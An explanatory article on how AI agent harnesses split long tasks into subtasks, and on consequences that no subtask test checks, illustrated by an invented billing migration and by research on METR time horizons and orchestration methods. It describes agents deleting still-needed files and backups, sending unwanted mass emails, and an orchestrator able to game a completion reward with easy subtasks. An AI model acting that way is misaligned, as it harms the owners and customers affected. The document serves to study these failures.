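# Splitting long AI agent tasks into subtasks, and the consequences the subtasks leave out

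## What a subtask specifies and what it can leave out

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, and reads each result before making the next call. People now give agents work that would take a skilled person hours or days. Most systems handle work of that length by splitting it into subtasks, each with its own goal and test of success. However, every subtask can pass its test while the whole job goes wrong, because the tests don't cover all the effects of the work.

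### The loop and the program around it

Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, write the loop as a short formula. At turn t the model receives a text c_t, its context, and produces a written response r_t, a choice of tool k_t and the arguments x_t for that tool. A program runs the tool, which returns an output o_t, and all of this goes onto the end of the context:

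c_{t+1} = c_t ⊕ (r_t, k_t, x_t, o_t)

The symbol ⊕ means "append". In this basic form, the context grows with every step and keeps every file the agent opens and every error message it receives. The agent can use only this context and what the model learned in training. If a manager mentioned a condition in a meeting and nobody typed it in, the agent can satisfy it only by luck.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The harness, which some researchers call a "scaffold", is the program around the model that supplies the tools, the memory, any written plan and the rules for stopping. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding products, are harnesses in this sense. A harness can also start a second agent with its own empty context.

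### How long a task an agent can finish

The usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs agents on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve for each agent that relates the chance of success to the human time. With time on a logarithmic scale the curve comes to

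P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where success reaches 80%, and it is always shorter.

When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer,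 and some capabilities are still improving exponentially; on the original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, has used Anthropic's internal index of model capability to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam reports that estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and argues that such figures greatly overstate what agents manage in practice.

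A time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knew the code would need less time. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for ten hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent may succeed reliably on some and fail reliably on others. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

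The trend in time horizons is also more certain than their absolute level. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could correspond to a true horizon of anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

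The figures are lower for work that wasn't designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, on their own, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Using the same data, Naam estimates that the length of task agents finish 80% of the time is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives a length 33 times as long. Part of that gap comes from measuring tasks by different people's time, since a specialist may be up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, but that would still leave a factor of about three. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks exclude by keeping only tasks that a program can score. METR has been adding tasks that require judgement, and models do worse on them. In one, according to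 Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. None of the original tasks involved other agents, and very few penalized mistakes. This matters for splitting because an agent can do well on such tasks and still be careless about how its actions affect anyone else's work.

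### Why systems split long tasks

METR counts work as a single task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. A long-horizon task like this needs many dependent actions, and early choices affect what is possible later. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of such a task by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so a simple task counts as short even if an agent fails at it fifty times.

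The tasks at issue resist splitting, but designers split them anyway for several reasons, of which limited context is probably the most pressing. Models reason less well as their context fills up, even before it reaches its limit. Designers therefore have one agent, the orchestrator, divide the work among subagents, each with a separate context. A hand-off is the message or file that passes work from one agent to another. In the design that Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested, the orchestrator sees only a subagent's final answer, not the steps behind it. On more than 80% of tasks with the stronger models, this design shortened the longest context that any one agent had to handle. It also used substantially more text in total, because the orchestrator has to repeat what it knows to each subagent.

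Splitting a task can also limit errors. As Wang and colleagues point out, even a small error rate per step compounds when each step depends on the last, and a system can interrupt this compounding by checking and repairing one part before starting the next. Splitting also lets independent parts run at the same time, which is mostly what people use subagents for now. Finally, a part is easier to check than the whole because the check covers less. A program can compare two record counts in a second, but a firm might need a month of invoices to find out whether its new billing system works.

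### The four components of a subtask

A subtask is a part of a task, defined by its inputs, its goal, a test for whether the goal was reached, and a condition for when the agent stops. A decomposition is the set of subtasks together with their order and dependencies.

The idea of specifying a subtask by where it starts and ends is older than language models. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, an "option" consists of the set of states in which it may begin, a policy for acting, and a condition for ending. Piriyakulkij and colleagues apply this to subagents by writing down what each one needs and what it must return. On 64 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of long agent tasks, subagents with such statements beat a single agent that loaded the same instructions into its own context. With an older set of instructions that seldom specified inputs or outputs,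 the single agent did as well or better. The 64 tasks were ones that already had successful runs to copy from, so the result may somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Still, it suggests that a subagent's performance depends heavily on how well its subtask is specified.

Their statement of what to return covers both the success test and the stopping condition. Keeping the two separate helps because an agent can stop without succeeding, such as when it exhausts its budget or a tool keeps failing.

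In an invented example, a firm asks an agent to move its 40,000 customer records to a new billing system, keep European data in Europe, and shut down the old system afterwards. The orchestrator splits the job as follows.

| Subtask | Inputs | Goal | Success test | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Login for the old system | Get the customer records out | The file holds 40,000 records | File complete, or three failed attempts |
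| Convert | The exported file; the new system's list of fields | Put the records into the new format | The new system's format checker reports no errors | No errors left, or two hours gone |
| Import | The converted file; login for the new system | Load the records | The new system shows 40,000 customers; 100 sampled records open with the right balance and attachments | Test passed, or upload fails twice |
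| Switch off | Administrator rights on the old system; word that the import passed | Retire the old system | The old system rejects logins, and the supplier confirms the closure | Confirmation arrives, or the supplier refuses |

It looks like a sensible plan, and most of the tests are ones that a careful person might write.

### Omitted consequences and ordinary errors

Suppose the conversion swaps days and months, so that some invoices are dated in month 13. The format checker rejects them, and the agent reads the error message and corrects its script. In an ordinary error like this one, a subtask fails its own test, so the system detects the error even if it is hard to fix.

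An omitted consequence is an effect of carrying out a subtask that matters to the whole task or its owner but that no subtask's success test checks. This means two possible outcomes would pass every test in the decomposition, though the owner would clearly prefer one of them. If the export loses a field and the import test happens to catch it, the firm has found the mistake late, but the loss is not an omitted consequence because one of the tests covered it. A test covers only the state of things when it runs, so it can miss effects that appear later.

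A test that is too weak for its own subtask's goal is a borderline case. The export test counts records, so a file with 40,000 garbled names would pass. If no later test examines the names, this falls under the definition, but fixing it only takes a better export test. Other omissions remain even when every test perfectly measures its own subtask's goal. They may well be common, since METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when scored on the work as a whole and not just on the result of an automatic test.

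### Four ways to pass every test and fail the task

All four subtasks in the invented migration pass their own tests, so local completion, the share of subtasks that pass, is 100%. That doesn't guarantee whole-task success, which requires the finished result to meet every requirement of the original task.

The import does not copy the attachments, which are the scanned contracts and letters that belong to customer records. It creates links to the files in the old system's storage. The links work when the test opens 100 records, but the switch-off then deletes the storage. This is an interaction, which means that one subtask undoes, blocks or changes what another needs. Neither subtask failed, and the only test that checked the attachments ran before the files were deleted. Changing the order would not help, because the records have to come out before the old system closes. Somebody has to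 add a step that copies the files.

Real agents make similar mistakes. Among the failures that Wang and colleagues catalogue is an agent that dropped a database's backup before the transfer of the data was complete, which left no way to recover. A test for "the backup is gone" would have passed. The same researchers build longer tasks by joining independent short ones, and they count the length of the result as the sum of the parts plus an extra term:

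H = H_1 + H_2 + … + H_k + ε

The ε stands for the actions needed only when jobs are combined, such as checking whether a robot knocked over a cylinder from one job while it stacked cubes for another. Neither job includes this check, so a decomposition that only lists the jobs will leave it out.

The export offers two formats. The quick one writes a single line per customer with the current balance, and the slower one also lists every past payment with its reference number. Both produce 40,000 records with correct balances, so the agent takes the quick one. Three weeks later a customer asks for a refund of a payment made in March, the new system has no record of it, and a clerk has to settle the request by hand. The export reached its goal in a way that made later work harder, whereas in the attachments example earlier work was undone. This is a loss of end-state value, which is how good a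 subtask's final state is for the rest of the task. The agent could easily have reversed its choice until the old system closed, after which the choice became permanent.

The firm did say that European data must stay in Europe. The orchestrator had that sentence in its context, but it told the importing subagent only to load the file into the new system, which stores data in the United States by default. This is a lost requirement, a condition in the original task that is missing or weakened in a subtask's instructions. The subagent followed its instructions and, because it had a separate context, could not know that a requirement was missing. Even a perfect test of that subtask would pass, because the requirement was lost before the subtask began.

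The new system sends an email to each new account, so when the import creates 40,000 accounts, 40,000 people receive a message inviting them to choose a password for a service they have never heard of. This is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not call for and that its success test does not check. Nobody had thought to give an instruction about email, so none was dropped. The emails also do no harm to the other three subtasks, so a review of how the subtasks fit together would probably miss them.

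The kinds can overlap. If the firm had written "keep all attachments" and the orchestrator had failed to pass it on, the missing files would count as both a lost requirement and an interaction. Wang and colleagues also allow one failed run to fall into several of their categories. The distinction is useful mainly for deciding where to look, whether at the other subtasks, the work still to come, the original instructions, or the world outside the task.

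### Why something always gets left out

Importing the records also changes the server's logs, the space left on its disks, the time of the next backup and the internal number of every customer. No list of tests covers everything an action changes. Longer lists help only up to a point. Subagents save context because each one sees little of what happens in the other subtasks, and a subagent that checked each action against the entire original task would need that whole task in its context, along with the state of every other subtask. The firm would then have more agents with overfull contexts than it had before splitting the task.

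It matters which omissions do harm, but often nobody can tell from the decomposition alone. For example, the new customer numbers are harmless unless someone in the finance department keeps a spreadsheet that looks customers up by the old ones.

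## How agents and their designers choose the subtasks

In the billing migration, the orchestrator divided the work into export, conversion, import and switch-off. If it had added a fifth subtask, "move the customers' documents", that subtask would have had its own goal and test, and the firm would probably have kept the attachments. Who divides a task, and by what criterion, therefore partly determines what the subtasks leave out.

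### Libraries written by hand

In hierarchical task network planning, which dates from the 1970s, an engineer decides how to divide tasks by writing a library of them in advance. The system can carry out primitive tasks directly, and the library lists their preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what the action changes). For each compound task, the library holds one or more methods. Each method has conditions for its use and a list of smaller tasks with their order. The planner replaces a compound task with the smaller tasks from a method whose conditions hold, and repeats this until only primitive tasks remain. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries another method.

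Suppose the library has two methods for "move customers to a new system". The first is for records without attached files and consists of the four subtasks in the example. The second adds a step that copies the files when there are any. An engineer who had once lost a client's contracts might well write the second method, and the planner would then use it whenever records had files.

The listed effects let the planner catch interactions between tasks. If the entry for "switch off" includes the deletion of the old storage, and a later task needs the files there, the planner finds the conflict before anything has happened. In the migration, it would find no conflict, because no later task needs the files. The firm's clerks need them when they open the contracts, perhaps months afterwards. The planner also assumes that an action changes only what its entry lists, so it would miss the 40,000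 emails unless the entry for the import mentioned them.

The drawback is that somebody has to write a library for every kind of job, whereas a language model can propose steps for almost anything. Designers now tend to define roles instead. One prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation to subagents, gives the orchestrator three kinds of subagent: one that only reads and gathers information, one that writes files and runs commands, and one that plans. The planner's duties include analysing dependencies, assessing risks and deciding how to validate the result. The prompt also includes worked examples, such as assigning three independent monthly summaries to three subagents at once. The model decides how to divide the task among the kinds of subagent the designer has defined.

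### Planning before acting and planning along the way

The simplest way to let a model choose the subtasks is to ask it for a complete plan and then carry out the plan in order, as Plan-and-Solve (2023) does. The model has only the task description and its general knowledge of similar tasks, so the plan can't reflect anything the agent discovers later. ReAct (2022) is at the other extreme and declares no subtasks. The model reasons about one step, takes it, reads the result and reasons again. In Plan-and-Act (2025), which falls between the two, the model writes a high-level plan and revises all of it as results come in.

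A plan written in advance can help an agent on some tasks and hurt it on others. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write plans for smaller models to follow. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 75% of the time with ReAct and 54% of the time with GPT-4o's plans on chores unlike those in the training data. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple experiments, GPT-4o's plans raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 30 to 38 out of 100.

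Tan and colleagues suspected that the plans had the wrong amount of detail. They had GPT-4o write five plans for each training task, each with three levels of increasing detail. They cut each plan off after one, two or three levels, which gave 15 versions, and had a small model attempt the task several times with each. For each task they chose the version with the highest average reward, breaking ties in favor of fewer levels, and they trained a planner to produce plans like these. Qwen2.5-7B reached 89% on the unfamiliar chores with this planner, and 83% with a similarly trained planner that always wrote a single level. On ScienceWorld the gain was smaller, and the new planner did slightly worse in two of the ten comparisons.

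This method splits a task according to how much detail a particular actor needs. The same migration might need three levels for a weak model and one for a strong model, and the researchers warn that their levels may not suit actors of very different ability. The reward comes from the simulation's scoring, so the planner earns no reward for adding a step to handle something the simulation does not score.

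*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses subgoals mainly to keep an agent from getting lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway in nearly half its runs on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Having a model split the goal into milestones while the agent worked raised the success rate of Gemini models by about 10 percentage points. The team also trained a small open model, Gemma3-12B, with extra reward for each milestone, and its success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. An earlier training method without milestones had brought another open model to 38.4%, so much of that rise probably comes from training on web tasks rather than the milestones.

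### Splitting only after a failure

ADaPT (Prasad et al., 2024) splits a task only after the executor has tried the whole task and failed. A planner then breaks it into smaller tasks, and the executor tries each of those. Any that it can't finish are split again. The boundaries between subtasks therefore depend on what the executor can do, and a better executor gets fewer and larger subtasks. This method avoids needless planning, which saved work when models failed often.

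ADaPT splits a task when the executor fails to complete it, which is a poor trigger for catching omitted consequences because they, by definition, make no test fail. An executor that loaded all 40,000 records with links to the old storage would report success, and no one would look at the import more closely. A failed attempt can also leave changes behind. If the first try at the migration stops halfway through the upload, 20,000 customers already have an email, and the smaller subtasks start from that state.

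### A graph of isolated subtasks

*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent planning over one growing history has to reason about flights, for example, while the hotel search is still in its context, and that one error can make it reconsider unrelated decisions. The paper's method, Task-Decoupled Planning, isolates each subtask. An orchestrator draws a graph showing which subtasks need the results of others. A planner and an executor then work on one subtask at a time and see only its description, the results of the subtasks it depends on, and their own actions so far.

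In outline, the algorithm is:

1. The orchestrator reads the task and the list of available actions, and writes the graph.
2. It selects every subtask whose predecessors are complete.
3. For each selected subtask, the planner writes a short plan, and the executor takes one action.
4. The orchestrator reads the result. If the subtask is complete, it moves on. If the result conflicts with the plan, the planner revises the plan for this subtask only. Otherwise the executor takes the next action.
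5. When the selected subtasks have finished, the orchestrator looks over the graph. It can rewrite the descriptions of unfinished subtasks, add subtasks or remove them.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the task is done or the agent runs out of steps.

For the billing migration, step 1 produces the same chain of four subtasks. Only the export is ready to start. Its planner receives an instruction to export 40,000 customer records, picks the quick format, and finishes. The orchestrator finds no reason to change the graph. During the conversion, the format checker rejects the invoices dated in month 13. This conflicts with the plan, so the planner revises the conversion script and leaves the export alone, as the method is designed to do.

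The import then loads the records but leaves their links pointing to the old storage. The orchestrator's one good chance to notice this is at step 5. If the import's result shows where the links point, the orchestrator can add a subtask to copy the files before the switch-off. It has no reason to do so if the result includes only that 40,000 records loaded and 100 samples opened correctly. The subagent that switches off the old system is told that the import passed, and it deletes the storage.

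The method's instructions make the second outcome more likely. Li and colleagues tell the orchestrator to choose subgoals that the available actions can carry out, include all essential steps in the graph, and prefer a direct path without "unnecessary intermediate verification". They tell the planner to plan only for its own subgoal. An orchestrator with those instructions could easily treat a check on where the attachments are stored as unnecessary verification. Each entry in the graph has a description and a list of dependencies but no separate success test, so the orchestrator has to judge from the description whether a subtask is complete.

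Li and colleagues compared the method with ReAct, with Plan-and-Act, and with a plan written once and never revised. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o on 100 ScienceWorld tasks, 100 HotpotQA questions (which require facts from several Wikipedia pages), and 120 TravelPlanner trips. The reduction of up to 82% in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) comes from HotpotQA, and it counts only the text the models wrote, compared with Plan-and-Act. On ScienceWorld the reduction was 70% to 75%. The reductions are this large partly because Plan-and-Act wastes tokens by repeatedly revising a global plan.

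The results on quality are more mixed. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the new method answered 73% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and ReAct 72%. With GPT-4o, it answered 69% and ReAct 73%. On ScienceWorld, each method did better with one of the two models. Isolation doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much on tasks like these.

TravelPlanner is the more interesting test because its requirements connect the parts of a plan. A trip has a total budget, so an expensive flight leaves less for the hotel. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the new method satisfied 32.5% of the hard constraints, such as the budget, while no other method satisfied more than 15%. But its plan met every requirement for only one trip out of 120. With GPT-4o, it produced no such plans, and Plan-and-Act produced three. Every method produced so few complete plans that the differences between them mean little.

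One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. A traveller with $1,900 wants to visit two cities in Illinois, but the flight subtask finds no return flight on the planned day. The planner looks for other transport within that subtask while the search for accommodation continues. Li and colleagues present this as a success, and it does save work. But another way home may cost more or take longer, and the subagent choosing hotels doesn't have that information. Only the orchestrator's review between rounds can connect the change in transport to the choice of hotel.

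### Splitting to match the available tools

A plan can be sensible and still contain a step that no tool can perform. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TaReD*, make this the main criterion. Their system represents each tool by a contract with four parts:

T = (In, Out, Pre, Eff)

Each tool has defined inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects on the world. The aim is to find the tree of subtasks that makes success most likely, in which every subtask at the bottom has a matching tool and each tool's preconditions hold when it is called.

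With hundreds of tools, the contracts would take up too much of the context, so the system arranges the tools by function into a tree before any task begins. Broad categories are at the top and single tools are at the bottom. Given a task, the agent starts at the top and opens only the branches that look relevant. If it thinks it can do the task directly, it reads the exact contracts and calls the tools. If not, it splits the task according to the functions it has found and repeats the process for each part.

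This could help with the attachments. If the new billing system's tools are grouped into separate branches for customer records, documents and messages, an agent that looks through them may realise that documents need their own subtask, even though nobody mentioned documents in the request.

It would help less with the emails. The contract for the upload tool might well list "sends an invitation to each new account" among its effects, but the agent reads full contracts only when a subtask is ready to run, after it has drawn the boundaries between subtasks. It could still turn the invitations off at that point, but an unwanted effect doesn't violate the matching condition, which requires only that a tool exists and that its preconditions hold.

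Mao and colleagues tested the system on the hardest tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 tools between them. All the methods used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A program checked the final state of the apps, and a task counted as completed only if it passed every check.

| Method | Tasks completed | Scenarios with every variant completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 29.3% | 16% |
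| ADaPT | 46.7% | 22% |
| ReAct | 51.3% | 26% |
| TaReD | 69.3% | 48% |

The 40-point gain is over Plan-and-Solve, the weakest of the three baselines. The gain over ReAct, which does not split the task at all, is 18 points. The baselines were also at a disadvantage because they could use only a subset of tools that a model had predicted they would need. When Mao and colleagues gave their own system the same subset, it completed 51.3% of tasks, the same as ReAct. In this test, splitting the task recursively brought no gain in completed tasks until the agent could also look for tools. A missing tool blocked 12% of the tasks outright. Putting all 457 short tool descriptions into the context raised completion only to 52.0%. Letting the agent look up tools missing from the subset raised it to 58.7%, and the rest of the gain came with the tree.

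### Orchestrators that learn what to delegate

Designers can also train an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for splits that work, instead of telling the model how to split the task as in the methods above. The best-documented commercial example is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026. According to the company's Kimi product site, the model can direct up to 100 subagents through up to 1,500 coordinated steps without predefined roles.

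*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, explains the training. Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a failure came from a bad split or a bad subagent. The reward has three parts:

r = λ_1 · r_parallel + λ_2 · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, since without it the model tended to do everything itself. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. This is a form of local completion, and an orchestrator that kept optimising it could do well by assigning subtasks that are easy to finish. The last term scores the final result. Moonshot reduces λ_1 and λ_2 to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counts.

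Training also limits the time a run may take, which Moonshot measures in "critical steps". In each stage the orchestrator's own steps count, plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) )

If one subagent needs 40 steps to import the customers, that stage takes 41 critical steps, counting one for the orchestrator. If four subagents each import a quarter of the file, taking 10, 10, 11 and 14 steps, the stage takes 15, which is the slowest subagent's 14 plus the orchestrator's one. The measure favours boundaries that divide the work evenly and let the parts run at once. The count stays the same even if a parent company is in one quarter and its branches are in another, so that the branches may arrive before the company they belong to.

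On searches that cover many sources, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. It also had a higher F1 score (79.0% against 72.8%), which combines how many of the right items a search found with how many of the items it found were right.

Later systems refine what the orchestrator decides and what it learns from:

- In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator specifies a subgoal, a selection of context, a set of tools and a budget for each subagent. It learns from the subagents' feedback as well as from the final reward. The specification has no separate success test, and a subagent ends its work by submitting a result.
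- *E³-Orch* (2026) rewards task performance and penalises cost. It also rewards plans that are complete, by which it means "well formed and executable".
- *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) separates two decisions, how to split the task and how to handle each part. The same split may succeed when several agents work on a difficult subtask together and fail when one agent has it alone. With only a final reward, the orchestrator can't tell which decision was wrong.

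The last of these also reports that trained orchestrators struggle to use workers they did not train with, and some independent evidence supports this. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had ten models orchestrate subagents on 400 problems of eight kinds. The orchestrators all used the same pool of subagents and could not call tools themselves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but averaged 32.8 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5. On wide searches, the kind of task on which Moonshot reported its gains, Kimi scored 12 and GPT-5.4 scored 39. Unfamiliar subagents may partly explain Kimi's low score, though the scoring also differed from Moonshot's. Across the ten models, orchestrators were worse at combining the subagents' results than at splitting the task or assigning the parts.

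It is unclear how common this kind of training is. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, covers only one industrial system whose developer had disclosed such training, Kimi K2.5. Anthropic and OpenAI document how Claude Code and Codex use several agents, but the survey found no public evidence that either was trained this way.

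### Bad plans and bad execution

Better plans matter only if bad plans are what make agents fail. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) found that the main bottleneck was execution. They compared plans written by a model with plans derived from experts' notes, then had models carry out the expert plans. The 104 tasks were on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. Even with the expert plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and nearly a third of the links it opened directly did not exist.

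These were small, cheap models from 2025, and current models make fewer such mistakes. As execution improves, a larger share of the remaining failures should come from the plans.

The study also found that the model's plans differed from the experts' mainly by adding steps. The model's plans had 5.5 subgoals per task, compared with 3.0 in the experts' plans, and nearly 30% of its steps matched nothing in the expert plan. Only 4% of the expert steps were missing entirely. When the researchers had the model write plans in a formal planning language with explicit preconditions and effects, the unmatched steps fell to 15%. The model sometimes kept a step but dropped a condition. For example, it turned an instruction to find Audis made between 1992 and 2015 into a filter for cars from before 2015, in both the ordinary and the formal version.

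The low figure for missing steps may be an underestimate, because comparing a plan with the expert's would not reveal a step that the expert also forgot.

An agent may also write a good plan and then ignore it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and passed each plan to an ordinary ReAct loop. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. On household chores, web navigation and software repair, the agents followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. They did better on WebArena, a fourth set of tasks. They followed long plans least often. On the household chores, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

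These percentages are rough because the program agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed with each other only about as well. Leaving a plan also isn't always a mistake, since an agent that finds one approach blocked should try another.

Oota and colleagues then replaced the general loop with programs that enforce the plan, for example by sending out each subgoal in turn. With DeepSeek-V4, success on the household chores rose from 48% to 84% when the program followed a hierarchy of subgoals. It reached 92% with a program that tried several plans and kept the best run, though that program also had more attempts. On software repair, the best program raised success less, from 36% to 44%. The models were not good at choosing among these programs. When DeepSeek-V4 picked the program for the household chores, it succeeded 72% of the time, well below the rate for using the best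 program every time.

How good a plan looked barely predicted whether it worked. On the household chores, a language model rated each plan from 0 to 3, and the correlation between rating and success never exceeded 0.18. Plans that averaged 2.84 led to 48% success in the general loop and 64% in a program that revised the remaining steps after each step. A reviewer who reads only the plan learns little about how the run will go. If the agent departs from the plan, interactions that the reviewer ruled out may still occur.

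### What the criteria take into account

Most of these methods choose boundaries so that an agent can carry out each part at a reasonable cost and in a context of manageable size. This makes sense because a subtask that no tool can perform will fail, and a program can count tokens or steps immediately, whereas it is hard to measure during a run how an export format will affect a refund three weeks later. Few of the methods account for effects outside the subtask, and those that do account for different ones.

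| Method | Who or what draws the boundaries | Main criterion | Effects outside the subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical task networks | An engineer, in advance | Known ways of doing the job | Those listed for each action |
| Plan-and-Solve | A model, before acting | The plan covers the task as described | No explicit check |
| ADaPT | A model, after a failure | The executor could not finish | No explicit check |
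| Task-Decoupled Planning | An orchestrator, with a review after each round | Available actions suffice; small context | Whether results upset the remaining subtasks |
| TaReD | A model, guided by a tree of tools | Every part has a matching tool | Those in a tool's contract, which the agent reads after the split |
| Kimi K2.5 | A trained orchestrator | Final result and time | Whatever the score for the final result covers |

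Hierarchical task networks and the review in Task-Decoupled Planning both check for interactions between subtasks. Neither check covers the customers' inboxes, since no subtask depends on them. The planner role in *MS-Eval* includes an instruction to assess risks, which is broad enough to cover the inboxes, but the model has to identify that risk itself.

Training on the final result can, in principle, address the widest range of consequences. If an orchestrator lost its reward whenever a migration sent 40,000 unwanted invitation emails, it would probably learn to turn the invitations off or to have a subagent check them. Nobody would need to tell it which subtask was responsible. But the people who design the training would first have to think of the emails and include them in the score.

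## When a task can be split without loss

If no part of a task affects any other part, solving every part solves the whole. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar guessing the whole combination will try about fifty billion billion combinations on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 50 tries per dial and 500 in all. The click is a success test for one part, and the burglar doesn't have to touch a dial again after it clicks.

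Long tasks can seldom be split without loss. Starting in the 1970s, researchers in AI planning, the study of how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal, worked out how parts of a task interfere with each other and when doing them in the right order prevents it.

### Independent, serializable and non-serializable subgoals

A subgoal is the condition that a subtask should make true. Subgoals are independent if an agent can achieve them in any order, each without regard to the others, and still complete the whole task. The dials of the faulty safe are independent.

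Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if an agent can achieve them in some order without having to undo any it has already achieved. Painting a ceiling and painting the floor below it are serializable because the agent can paint the ceiling first and avoid dripping paint on a finished floor. If subgoals are not serializable, every order forces the agent to undo an achieved subgoal, at least temporarily.

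An orchestrator that splits a task into independent subgoals only has to make sure the list is complete. If the subgoals are serializable but not independent, it also has to find an order that doesn't break finished work. If they are not serializable, every order will break some finished work.

### The Sussman anomaly

The standard example of conflicting subgoals uses three blocks. C sits on A, and A and B stand on a table. A robot can move one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower of A on B on C, and the obvious subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C". Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly after Gerald Sussman, whose thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), presented HACKER, a problem-solving program that improved with practice.

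Suppose the robot starts with "A on B". C is on top of A, so the robot moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then can't put B on C without taking A off again. If the robot starts with "B on C" instead, it needs only one move, but A is left at the bottom of a stack, and the robot has to take B off C to reach it.

| Move | "A on B" first | "B on C" first | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
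| 2 | A onto B | B to the table (undoes "B on C") | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table (undoes "A on B") | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | B onto C | |
| 5 | A onto B | A onto B | |

The best plan achieves "B on C" before "A on B" and undoes neither, but its first move, C to the table, is needed only for "A on B", since B and C are both free at the start. A subagent assigned only "B on C" would finish in one move and pass its test, and the next subagent would have to undo that work. For this reason, planning researchers treat the two subgoals as non-serializable.

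STRIPS, a planner from 1971, took the subgoals in turn and did not check whether an earlier one still held. Tate's *Interacting Goals and Their Use* (1975) traces how it arrives at a five-step plan. HACKER did check, and it detected a violation when block A was taken off block B, which undid an earlier subgoal. It then tried the subgoals in the other order, which led to a second violation. Finally, it allowed the violation and produced the same plan as STRIPS.

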